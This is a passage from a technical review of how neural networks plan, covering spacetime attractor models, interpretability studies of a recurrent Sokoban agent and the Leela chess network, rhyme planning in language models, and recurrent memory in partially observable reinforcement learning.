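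The connections also contained a map of the network's maze. The team estimated how strongly the patterns for successive moments influenced each other, and these strengths correlated at 0.91 with that map and at 0.72 with maps of control mazes. The second correlation was probably so high because mazes on the same grid have a lot in common. Of the 120 possible pairs of places, 96 are not neighbours on the grid, so no maze links them directly.

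A trained network had to remember its plan for six moves without reward input. During this period its connections included a component that copied information from the patterns for later moments to those for earlier ones. This resembles the chains of units described earlier. A chain suits a plan because the plan gets shorter with every move, so the chain needs no more stages than the plan has steps. So even here, the network's memory of its plan is not clear evidence of a stable state.

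Networks with too few units failed. The team tried sizes from 50 to 800 units, and both performance and the representation of the future levelled off at about 300. They infer that training does not readily find other solutions to this task. That is plausible for networks of this type, but the small networks may have failed because they lacked the capacity for the task, whichever method they used.

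Networks trained on the easier tasks of reaching a stationary or a moving goal did not reliably learn an explicit representation of the future, and they failed on the reward landscape. Most of them seemed to represent whether the agent would visit a place at some point, but not when. Their solutions also needed less activity and smaller weights than a spacetime attractor. This matters because reaching a single fixed target is the most familiar kind of goal pursuit.

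In another experiment, the maze changed on every trial and the networks received the wall positions as input. These networks did nearly as well as those trained in one maze. They represented future moves from one place to another, and the input for a wall suppressed the moves that would pass through it. The remaining connections matched the current maze, so a network can plan in a new maze of a familiar kind without changing its weights. The team suggests, but did not test, that the same mechanism could handle a locked door, where planning to fetch the key would lift the suppression of the later move through the door.

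### The doubt about attractors

To test for attractors, the team disturbed the trained networks much as experimenters had disturbed the mouse's motor cortex. They built a maze with two good routes, one slightly better than the other. After planning, the network represented the better route, and a weak push did not change this. A strong push towards a single place on the other route made the network represent that whole route, including places the push had not targeted. Pushes of similar size in random directions had little effect.

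When the push ended, the handmade network stayed with the second route, so that route was another stable state under the same inputs. The trained network went back to the better route. The team concludes that the undisturbed trained network has only one stable fixed point, and suggests that this makes it less likely to get stuck in a poor plan. One such test can't rule out other stable states, but it does show that the second route, the obvious candidate, wasn't stable in the trained network.

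*eLife* published the first version of *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* in March 2026 with two reviews and an editors' assessment. The editors called the work important and the evidence solid for most of its claims, but found it unclear whether the dynamics have the "defining characteristics of attractors". One reviewer objected that the trained networks ran for very few time steps and had units that responded slowly, whereas attractor networks generate their patterns over long periods. The push test partly addresses this objection, because the team ran the network for 20 time constants during the push and another 20 after it. That is long enough to show a return to a stable state, but it doesn't show that the network has more than one.

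The other reviewer asked whether plans persist without continuing input. The published version, which appeared in October 2026, includes a simulation that tests this in the handmade model. When the team set the reward inputs to zero after the network had settled, the plan was replaced by diffuse activity around the agent's current location. The handmade model therefore has no memory of its goal by Khona and Fiete's criterion, that states should outlast the input that selected them. It has several stable states only while something else supplies the goal. The published version now states that the model's fixed points depend on sustained input, unlike those of the ring and grid networks that inspired it.

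The first reviewer also suspected that the reward inputs already contain most of the plan. That overstates what the reward landscape provides. A reward at a given place and time is the same whatever the agent does, and the network has to combine it with the maze. In the example with S, the rewards alone don't show that going to R rules out reaching G. The trained networks' choices also followed the long-term value of a move more closely than its immediate reward. But the reviewer is right that some other system must predict what will be rewarding, where and when. The team assumes that these predictions are available and correct, and leaves how to make them for later work.

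The second reviewer also considered six moves in a small maze too easy a test for a theory of planning. The published version adds tests of the handmade model with plans of 16 and 32 moves, and couples several attractors so that one makes a coarse plan and another fills in the details. The reviewer also asked whether networks trained on tasks of fixed length might develop some representation of time anyway. The networks trained on simpler goals are useful evidence on this question, because most of them did not develop the explicit representation, although their trials also lasted at most six moves.

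### Planning without several stable plans

The reward landscape does not require settling at all. The team compared the trained networks' activity with that of an agent that works backwards from the end of the trial, using the rule

V(i,d) = R(i,d) + max V(k,d+1),

where the maximum is over the places k that the agent can reach from i. In the example with the extra reward at R, the values at move two are 1 for G and 0 for D, so those at move one are 1 for L and 0.5 for R, and the agent goes to L. Six steps of this calculation are enough for a plan of six moves, and a feedforward network could carry out each step in its own set of layers. The result is exactly optimal, with no risk of settling on the wrong route. The spacetime attractor doesn't even have a loop's usual advantage of needing fewer units, because it has separate ones for every future moment.

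The trained networks learned recurrent dynamics that resemble the model, even when they received reward information throughout the trial, a version of the task that the team notes a feedforward strategy could in theory solve. This is evidence about what training finds in networks that already have recurrent connections, and the result may also depend on the training method. The team trained every network to copy optimal moves. It expects reinforcement learning to give similar results but has not tested this, and the two methods led to different dynamics in Kononov and colleagues' networks.

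If the team is right that its trained network has a single stable plan for each set of inputs, the network's good planning is evidence that planning doesn't need several stable states. In that case, De Geeter and colleagues' point about single stable states also implies that a network without a loop could compute the same plans from the same inputs. Several stable plans would still help an agent choose between equally good routes or keep to a route it has started, but the handmade model shows that they can also keep the agent on a worse route.

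A recurrent agent can also plan by sampling imagined sequences of actions from its own policy, as in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024). That agent learns to sample when the benefit outweighs the time it takes. The spacetime attractor's designers expect brains to use both settling and this kind of search. Settling is fast where the connections already contain a map of the surroundings, while search is slower but adapts more easily to an unfamiliar place.

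## A recurrent game-playing agent examined from inside

The networks that learned to plan like the spacetime attractor did so by copying an optimal agent. Another recurrent agent learned to plan from reward alone by playing Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can leave a box stuck against a wall and make the puzzle unsolvable. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained this agent without giving it the rules of the game or a search procedure. Later researchers traced its planning to individual connections.

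The agent sees the whole board, including the boxes and targets, before every move, so it doesn't have to remember its goal. Recurrence can still help it work out a plan or keep one it has already made.

### The agent and its two loops

Guez and colleagues called their design a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Its state is a stack of grids called channels, each with one number for every square of the board. The most studied version has three layers of 32 channels. A layer updates each square by combining the numbers at that square and its eight neighbours, using a small table of weights, called a kernel, that is the same everywhere on the board. Information spreads one square at a time, except through a shortcut that shares averages and maximums across the whole grid. The network loops over depth by running the three layers three times before each move, and over time by carrying its state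 forward to the next move.

The agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushed onto a target. It lost 1 point for each box it pushed off a target and a small amount for every step. After a billion steps of practice it solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty, compared with 96% for a large network without recurrence.

The agent doesn't seem to need to repeat its layers within a move. Guez and colleagues also trained a network with nine different layers, each of which ran once per move. It learned medium-difficulty levels more slowly than the network with three repeated layers, but eventually solved 94% of them, compared with 91.5%. Both networks carried their state from move to move.

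The team also trained a network with neither loop. It had a single layer that ran once per move, and they reset its state every time. It still solved about 95% of the ordinary levels. For the medium-difficulty set, they kept only levels that this network failed to solve in ten attempts. Most later experiments therefore use levels chosen because a network without a loop failed them. But that network was also very shallow, so its failures don't show that it needed a loop.

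### Thinking time and pacing

Guez and colleagues made the trained agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, and it then solved about 5% more of the medium levels. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of the agent and found a gain of 4.7% from six "thinking steps". The network receives the same picture of the board throughout these steps, so any improvement must come from changes in its internal state. The extra levels it solved tended to have longer solutions. In these levels, the agent without thinking time typically pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early.

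Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, designed levels to bring out this kind of mistake. A box and a target stand at the entrance to a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. If the agent pushes the nearer box onto the nearer target first, the box blocks the corridor and the agent can't finish the level. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor was two squares long and three when it was 14 squares long. This fits the idea that the plan has to spread along the corridor before it can affect the first move.

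The agent also gains time on its own by pacing. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that it sometimes walks in a circle back to the same square without touching a box, even though each step reduces its reward. They recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium levels, most of which began within the first five steps. Six thinking steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early cycles. In *Pacing Outside the Box*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) report that 82% of the cycles disappeared when they replaced each one with the same number of thinking steps. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then made the same moves for at least 30 steps as it had after pacing.

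To check whether training encourages pacing, Taufeeque and colleagues trained new agents with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more these agents did it, while the total time they spent in cycles, including standing still, stayed about the same. The most likely explanation is that pacing gives the network time to improve its plan before making a push it can't undo. On average, the plan improved faster during cycles than at comparable moments outside them, but the two ranges overlapped, and some cycles may still be accidental.

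### Reading the plan and changing it

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". Each probe read only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square, yet it did far better than a probe that read the board itself. Drawn as arrows, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the team made the agent stand still for five steps, during which its layers ran 15 times, the probes' predictions of its later actions became steadily more accurate.

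The team then changed the agent's plan in levels that offered a short route and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the network's state along the short route, and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long route. When they did this in the third layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of trials. In levels with two routes for a box, it pushed the box the long way in 80.6% of trials. Random patterns of similar size had these effects in only 27.8% and 4.1% of trials, respectively.

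These results show that the agent uses the plan that the probes detect. They are weaker evidence about whether a plan can sustain itself, because the team reapplied the "never" pattern at every step.

### How the connections build a path

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues showed that the plan can be read from the network's state without probes. They identified 59 of the 96 channels as "path channels", which store future moves. For example, a high number at a square in a "box right" channel means the agent is going to push a box right from that square. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others, the long-term channels, cover later ones. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second push until the agent has made the first.

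To test whether the network relies on these stored moves, the team erased what the path channels had carried over from earlier steps and let the network recompute them from the latest observation. The solve rate on medium levels fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%. The trained agent therefore depends heavily on carrying its plan from move to move, although an agent trained without a carried plan might solve more levels than this one did after the erasure.

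A simplified rule shows how the network builds a path. Let r(x,t) be the activity of a "box right" channel at square x of a row, and d(x,t) the activity of a "box down" channel at the same square. Then

r(x,t+1) = S[s r(x,t) + a r(x−1,t) + b r(x+1,t) − c d(x,t) + I(x)],

where S keeps the activity within limits and I(x) is the input from the board. The weight a extends a path forward, in the direction of the push, and b extends it backward. The weight s lets activity support itself, and c makes the two directions compete. In the real network, several channels and layers share this work, and other kernels let a path turn a corner.

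Suppose a box is at square 0 and its target is at square 5. The agent has to push the box right from squares 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Input from the board activates the channel at square 0, where the box is, and at square 4, next to the target. After one pass, the channel is also active at squares 1 and 3, and after a second, the two halves of the path meet at square 2. Building the path from the box alone would take four passes instead of two.

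The kernels would extend the path past the target, but negative input there cancels the overshoot. Walls also produce negative input, so r becomes negative where a path runs into a wall. The same kernels that extended the path then spread this negative activity back along it, which removes the path.

The DRC adds its forward and backward messages, whereas the spacetime attractor multiplies them, so half a path can be active in the DRC before it connects to the other half. The DRC also has units for each place and direction, but they distinguish only roughly between soon and later.

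### Two plans taking shape

Taufeeque and colleagues traced one plan in a level where the target lay below and to the right of the box. The agent had two equally good routes. It could push the box down and then right, or right and then down. By the second pass through the layers, parts of both routes were visible, and the "down" and "right" channels were about equally active at the box's square. Over the next few passes, the kernels extended both routes forward from the box and backward from the target.

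At the same time, the "down" and "right" channels competed at the box's square. After four passes, "down" had suppressed "right" because its self-excitation was slightly stronger. When the team deleted the connections between these channels, both routes stayed active.

To push a box along its planned path, the agent has to stand behind the box. The network therefore copies the path, shifted by one square, into channels for the agent's own movements. Other channels pick out the move at the agent's current square and spread it across the grid, where the final layers read it. After the agent moves, the new picture of the board clears that move from the plan and leaves the rest.

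In a larger level, the network first built a dead-end path. The path grew backward from the target and continued straight at a junction, because the kernels for straight paths have larger weights than those for turns. It then turned at one wall and ran into another. Negative activity spread from that second wall back toward the junction, which let a different path grow from the junction and join the one coming from the box. When the team made the activity at the wall positive instead, the dead-end path survived, and the network planned to push the box through the wall.

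They repeated this test in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a square with negative activity. Making that activity positive prevented the weakening in 85% of cases in the long-term channels and 49% in the short-term ones. The lower figure is unsurprising because short-term channels also turn negative when they lose a competition with another direction.

Taufeeque and colleagues worked out these details by hand in one network. Using an automated method, they then found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four other separately trained networks, although the pattern of competition was clear in only most of them. They could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels, and they do not know how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another.

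### The dispute over search

Researchers disagree about whether to call this process search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several possible plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not do this. They saw the network replace one plan with another but found no sign that it held two plans at once or gave each plan a separate value. The thinking time a level required also did not match the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

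Bush and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by watching how the arrows changed. The network dropped routes that turned out to be impossible, and when it had planned to push two boxes to the same target, it redirected one of them. They described the process as a bidirectional search that extends many paths in parallel.

In their 2025 analysis, Taufeeque and colleagues show two routes active at once and a mechanism that chooses between them, which is part of what the 2024 work had failed to find. They liken a route's activity to an estimate of its value. But this activity does not reflect the number of steps in the route, even though the agent loses reward with every step. The network normally prefers short routes only because they are complete sooner.

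The DRC clearly builds alternative paths and picks one, but it picks the path with the strongest activity, which is not always the one that would earn the most reward. To demonstrate this, the team started the network with parts of two routes already in its state, one 13 moves long and the other 7. When each was two squares short of the target, the network chose the longer route. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. By the 2024 definition, this process is search only if the strength of a path counts as a prediction of its outcome.

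### Does the plan settle into an attractor?

The competition between directions resembles the one in Wang's model of decision-making. The DRC developed this competition early, after about 19 million of its 2 billion training steps. The experiment with the two unfinished routes also resembles a test of basins of attraction, because the network's starting state determined which route won.

However, this kind of competition does not guarantee two stable states. In the simplified rule, suppose "right" and "down" have the same weights and receive equal support from their neighbours and the board. As long as S does not limit the activity, each pass multiplies the difference between their activities by s + c. The difference grows if s + c is greater than 1 and shrinks if it is less than 1. Taufeeque and colleagues report average weights of about 0.5 for self-excitation and 0.2 for inhibition, but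 we can't tell from these averages whether the difference grows or shrinks, because several channels and layers contribute to each direction.

Neither Bush and colleagues nor Taufeeque and colleagues report a search for fixed points, and neither group removed the boxes and targets from view to see whether a plan would outlast the input that produced it. So the DRC has not passed Khona and Fiete's test for attractors that store information.

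Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) came closest to testing recovery after a disturbance in two simple levels, where they described the agent's plans as "bistable and unstable". In one level, the agent had two equally good paths. Without intervention, it took three steps to the right, came back and went left. When the team altered its state on the first step to favour one path, it followed that path to the end. This could mean that each path was a stable state, but the agent's own movement may also explain the result, because each step along a path makes that path the shorter one.

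In the other level, which was almost empty, the team forced a roundabout plan on the agent for four steps. As soon as they stopped, it switched to a shorter route, so the roundabout plan was not stable enough to last without the forcing. The team notes that they altered only one square at a time, so the rest of the state may still have favoured another plan. The trained network in the spacetime attractor work also returned to the better of two routes after it was perturbed.

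Some evidence suggests that the DRC's state doesn't always settle at a fixed point. If it did, further thinking steps would change nothing, yet the DRC did slightly worse with more than 16 of them. It solved one level with 0 to 16 thinking steps but failed with 32 or more. Bush and colleagues also tested the network on boards without the agent. It still planned routes from boxes to targets, but in some cases the plan disappeared after many steps, even though the board hadn't changed.

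The network sometimes keeps a plan when a better one is available. When Bush and colleagues added a wall that blocked a planned route, the network found another. When they removed a wall to open a better route, it switched in three of their five examples and kept its old plan in the other two. They suggest that it may treat some plans as finished. An attractor could also produce this behaviour, but the old route still worked on the changed board, so input from the board could have sustained the plan without one.

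The way the network keeps its plan resembles the mutual support in attractor models. The DRC is based on the LSTM, a recurrent unit with a memory cell designed to hold information over time. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the contents of these cells with their average values at the start of each step, performance fell by only about 21%. When they did the same to the rest of the network's state, it solved no levels. The plan therefore lasts mainly because the kernels keep rebuilding it, with each part of a path supporting the parts next to it.

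This support works only over short distances. On 40-by-40 boards, paths faded after 10 to 15 squares, and the agent failed. Multiplying the weights that maintain the state by 1.2 let paths grow further, and the agent solved some larger levels. With still larger weights, the network could fail to erase a wrong path, while activity elsewhere on the board changed chaotically. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, where a path can reach from a box to its target before it fades.

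## Planning in networks that have no loop

The DRC agent repeats its layers and carries its plan from move to move, so its success doesn't show whether planning needs a loop. A network that plays chess without a loop is a more direct test. Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine built on a neural network, normally combines a network that suggests moves with a program that searches through possible continuations. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the search program. It is a transformer that passes its input once through 15 layers and outputs a probability for every legal move. Its developers trained it on the results of searches by an earlier version, so a loop helped produce its training data but isn't used to choose its moves. It still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

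A chess position contains the whole problem. The aim of the game never changes, and the team adjusted the network to work from the current board alone, so Leela has nothing to remember. Experiments on it can therefore test whether an agent needs a loop to work out a plan, but not whether it needs one to remember a goal it can no longer observe.

### Future moves within a single pass

Jenner and colleagues wanted positions that rules of thumb would not solve. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a best line of at least three moves, counting both players'. They discarded puzzles that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve, and those that Leela itself got wrong, since there was no reason to expect it to represent a solution it had missed. About 22,500 puzzles remained. Many involve a sacrifice, in which a player gives up a piece for a later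 gain. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% before the selection. The team's results were weaker in the other 17%.

In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, its activity for h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move. The team could test one square at a time because Leela keeps a separate list of numbers for each square. For each puzzle, they altered the board slightly, for example by removing a piece, in a way that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original board and replaced its numbers for one square, at one layer, with those from the altered board.

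When they did this in layer 10 to the square where the third move would land, the log odds of the correct move fell by 1.88 on average. A fall of 1.88 in log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), would take a probability p from 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the squares where the first and third moves land, the most influential square in each puzzle produced an average fall of only 0.55, which would take 50% to 37%. The altered square mattered most in early layers, the third move's square in middle layers and the first move's square in late ones.

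Attention heads, the components that copy information between squares, help explain this shift. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square, backward in the order of play. This connection is one of about 1.5 million in the network. Setting its strength to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together.

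Other heads connect squares that a particular piece could move between, and the team found 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. The team stopped the heads for the piece that makes the third move from reading the square where it would land, so that Leela could not use them to work out what the piece would do there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles whose best line continued beyond that move.

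A probe given the first move's destination square identified the third move's destination square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for probes trained on a network with random weights. Together with the interventions, this is strong evidence that Leela represents future moves and uses them. The team did not test whether Leela compares different lines of play.

### Longer lines and rival moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. The seventh move, which is the player's own fourth, seems to be close to the limit of Leela's look-ahead. Probes located its square with low accuracy, though better than on a random network.

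How much a future move matters depends on the pattern of captures. The fifth move's square had a strong effect when the opponent had just captured the piece that made the third move, but very little when the fifth move captured a piece that had just moved. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent immediately captured the first piece and the third move went elsewhere. When all three moves went to different squares, no single head had a large effect. Leela therefore doesn't seem to use the same procedure in every position, although Cruz suggests that it handles the third, fifth and seventh moves similarly.

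Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with alternative lines of play. Disrupting the squares that belonged to one line often made Leela choose the other. This is closer to search than following a single line, because Leela has an alternative available when the preferred line fails.

### Solutions that the network finds and then drops

Leela sometimes represents a winning line but plays a different move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) passed each layer's activity to the output stage, skipping the later layers, to see which move that layer favoured. In many puzzles a middle layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles" and repeated the earlier experiments on them. The third move's square still had an unusually large effect, the head in layer 12 still carried information back from it, and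 probes still identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

The later layers increasingly favoured safe play. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87% required a sacrifice, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead of the solution. To test whether caution caused these failures, the team altered activity in the second-to-last layer so that Leela gave less weight to the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led Leela to solve 519 puzzles it had previously missed and miss 129 it had previously solved, so caution sometimes helped.

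When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that Leela's network is trained to imitate, it put an average of 93% of its visits on the correct move in these puzzles, so the training goal doesn't explain the network's errors. They suggest that the network learned a preference that is sensible in ordinary games and applied it where it doesn't fit. The definition of goal-directed processing adopted at the start also requires a representation of an outcome to govern the choice of action, which doesn't happen in these puzzles. A loop outside the network can correct the mistake, because the full engine finds the solutions if it has enough time to search.

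### A Sokoban plan built from layer to layer

Bush and colleagues also trained a network without a loop to play Sokoban, using the same training method as for their DRC. It was a residual network with 24 blocks of layers, each of which added a correction to the activity it received. The network ran once per move and kept no activity between moves, so it had to compute its plan from the board each time.

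Probes read the planned box movements more accurately with each block until about the tenth, and the agent's own movements until about the sixteenth. This order makes sense, because the agent can't work out where to stand until it knows which way to push. In one level the network at first planned to push two boxes onto the same target, then redirected one of them. But in two of the four illustrated levels, the plan was still wrong at the tenth block.

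Adding the probes' patterns to the network's activity changed the route it took, so the network used the plan as well as representing it. This worked very well at the first block, even though the probes decoded the plan more accurately at later blocks. Bush and colleagues call the evidence from this network preliminary.

The residual network is roughly the DRC with its loop unfolded, except that its blocks don't share weights. It can improve a plan over 24 successive blocks before each move, whereas the DRC makes nine passes through its layers. Removing recurrence seems to reduce performance only modestly, because Guez and colleagues' large network without recurrence solved nearly as many ordinary levels as the DRC, though it failed about four times as often.

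Repeating one layer also worked less well than using several different layers. Bush and colleagues trained two other recurrent agents for 100 million steps each. The agent with nine different layers, each run once per move, solved 94.2% of new levels, while the agent that ran a single layer nine times per move solved 84.9%. But the first agent had many more trainable weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repetition.

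### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model reads back its own words, but it produces each new word in a single pass through its layers. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic looked for planning within such a pass by asking Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model's second line ended in "starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, its activity contained a representation of "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model ended the line with "powerful habit" instead, and the words leading up to the rhyme changed too.

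Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, note that this evidence came from a few examples in one closed model. They tested 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhymes, they calculated the average difference in a model's activity between first lines ending in one rhyme and first lines ending in the other, then added that difference to the activity at the end of a new first line. This reliably changed the rhyme in most models. It also changed earlier words. For example, a line about joy that "will sing" became one "bathed in a golden light".

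Maar and colleagues then removed the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the model to fill the gap. It produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the model had chosen its words to lead up to the rhyme. They conclude that this kind of planning is universal in language models.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) applied a stricter test to five Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters and reached a more cautious conclusion. They also pushed the models towards a new rhyme, which the larger ones produced about 40% of the time. But the words the models wrote when pushed made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the original words did. For most of the line, the ending seemed to have little influence on the models' choice of words. Near the end, the models retrieved the rhyme sound from the first line.

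The same models showed clearer planning over one or two words. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model usually chose correctly. When Hanna and Ameisen switched off its representation of "accountant", it became less likely to write "an".

Models differ in where they hold the information they use to choose a rhyme, which helps to explain the disagreement over rhymes. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that probes could read the coming rhyme from activity at the line break in the largest models of three families. When they replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme, in up to 63% of samples. In the other models, the replacement had almost no effect at the line break but a strong effect at the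 last word of the first line, so these models didn't use the information at the line break to choose the rhyme.

Maar and colleagues got their most consistent results by changing activity at that last word. This is weaker evidence of a plan because the word sets the rhyme, so changing its representation is much like giving the model a different cue. Their test with the missing words still suggests some preparation, but a model can prepare for a sound without having chosen a particular word.

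Neither way of rhyming requires self-sustaining activity. In these models, activity at earlier words stays fixed while later words are written, and each new pass can use it. Gemma-3-27B can use a rhyme prepared at the line break, and the other models can use the original cue. Because the cue stays available throughout the couplet, success at rhyming is weak evidence of how an agent would behave once its instruction had disappeared from its input.

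### How many steps fit into one pass

Layers can act as the steps of an unfolded loop, but a network has a limited number of them. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how many planning steps language models could learn to carry out before producing an answer. Their task used a set of connected points, with several branches of equal length leading out from a centre. The model saw a shuffled list of the connections and the end point of one branch, and had to name the first point on that branch. Nothing near the centre distinguished the branches, so the model had to trace the connections. They counted a branch of five points as five planning steps.

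A small transformer trained from scratch managed three planning steps. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B managed five after training on the task, and GPT-5.4 (March 2026) managed seven with examples in its prompt and written reasoning turned off. In the small transformer, attention moved back from the end point towards the centre over successive layers, much as an attention head in layer 12 of Leela moves information from a later move to an earlier one.

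The layers could compute more than these figures show. Models trained on five-step problems could solve some with eight steps, yet models trained on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small transformers learned at least 15 steps when trained on easy and hard problems together. The main difficulty is therefore discovering the method when training rewards only a correct final answer. Models that the team trained to write out the path learned to solve 20-step problems within 20 training updates.

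### Do the layers settle?

A network that improves a plan from layer to layer might seem to be settling into an attractor. In a residual network, the state x after block k changes roughly according to

x(k+1) = x(k) + fₖ(x(k)),

where fₖ is the correction that the block computes. An attractor belongs to one update rule applied repeatedly, but here each block has its own rule. A state that one block leaves unchanged may be altered by the next, so the strict definition doesn't apply. A looser version would be that successive blocks all pull nearby states towards the same plan.

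Steady improvement in a plan from block to block doesn't show that the network would correct an error. Suppose a correct plan corresponds to x = 1 and the network starts at 0. Four blocks could each add 0.25, or each could close half of the remaining gap, giving 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.94. A probe would find a better plan after every block in both cases. But an error of 0.2 introduced after the second block would remain in full at the end if the blocks add fixed amounts, and would shrink to 0.05 if they halve the gap.

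An experimenter could make the same comparison in a real network by slightly disturbing a middle layer and measuring whether the difference shrinks in later layers. If the network had several basins of attraction, a stronger push towards part of another route should make the later layers complete that route. Running one of the last layers twice should also barely change a settled plan.

Existing results give little support to the idea that these networks settle on an answer, because a settled answer would not change in the last layers. In the chess network Leela, the ranking of moves at the middle layers had almost no correlation with the final ranking, and agreement rose sharply only near the end. The last three layers raised its playing strength by more than 1,100 rating points. Leela solved some puzzles at an earlier layer but got them wrong in its final output. In 63% of these, the correct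 move still ranked first just before the final layer's last processing step, which then replaced it.

However, a middle layer may contain a good plan that the output stage can't yet decode, so these rankings could exaggerate how much the plan changes. The Sokoban network's plan became harder to decode in the later blocks, which could mean that the plan was unstable, or that the network no longer needed all of it after computing the next move.

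## Agents compared with different kinds of memory

The chess and Sokoban networks without loops needed no memory of the past, but an agent that sees only part of its situation does. To find out which kind of memory works best, researchers swap the memory while keeping the task and learning method the same, then compare how much reward the agents earn.

The simplest agent in these comparisons has no memory and acts on its current observation. A transformer can look back over stored observations. Gated recurrent networks, such as the LSTM and the simpler GRU (gated recurrent unit), calculate at each step how much of their state to replace. A GRU follows

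h(t+1) = (1 − z) h(t) + z c,

where c is a candidate for the new state and the gate z, between 0 and 1, depends on the current state and input. The unit keeps its old state when z is near 0 and takes the new one when z is near 1. A linear recurrent unit (LRU) has no such gate. It follows

h(t+1) = Λ h(t) + B u(t),

where Λ multiplies each number in the state by a fixed factor and B weights the input.

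### Memories left at random weights

In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) tested whether the memory needs training. They froze the recurrent units of GRUs and LRUs at their random starting weights and trained the layers around them. The frozen agents had 30% to 53% as many trainable weights as the ordinary ones.

The team tested agents on four kinds of task. In MemoryChain, the agent sees a one-bit cue at the first step, then only zeros, and has to report the cue at the end. POPGym is a standard collection of small games that hide information from the agent. The continuous-control tasks use simulated robots whose positions or velocities are hidden. The image tasks come from POPGym Arcade, a version of POPGym with Atari-style graphics.

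| Test | Trained LRU | Frozen LRU | Trained GRU | Frozen GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryChain: longest delay with perfect recall | 512 steps | 256 steps | 128 steps | 128 steps |
| POPGym: average return in 18 settings | 0.458 | 0.464 | 0.435 | 0.386 |
| Continuous control: average return in 7 settings | 831.9 | 791.8 | 842.8 | 772.9 |
| Image tasks: average return in 4 games | 0.624 | 0.694 | 0.676 | 0.643 |

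The memoryless agent averaged about zero on POPGym, so the frozen memories were clearly useful. But in seven of the 18 settings, the trained GRU scored at most 0.1 higher than the memoryless agent. Some of these settings were too hard for every agent and others didn't reward memory, so similar scores in these settings aren't evidence that a frozen memory is as good as a trained one.

The frozen GRU fell furthest behind the trained GRU in a few tasks. It scored 680, compared with 900 for the trained GRU, when a simulated cheetah had to run without sensing its velocity. In a task of catching a ball in a cup without sensing positions, it scored 677, compared with 970. The spread of scores in the ball task suggests that about three of the ten runs failed completely while the rest did as well as the trained GRU. The frozen LRU's lead on the image tasks came mainly from one game, Battleship, in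 which the trained LRU's results varied widely between runs. The team also used different learning rates for frozen and trained agents, six times higher for the frozen ones in the image tasks, so tuning may explain part of any difference.

With the recurrent units frozen, training the layers that recombine their outputs still raised the LRU's POPGym score from 0.392 to 0.464 and the GRU's from 0.341 to 0.386.

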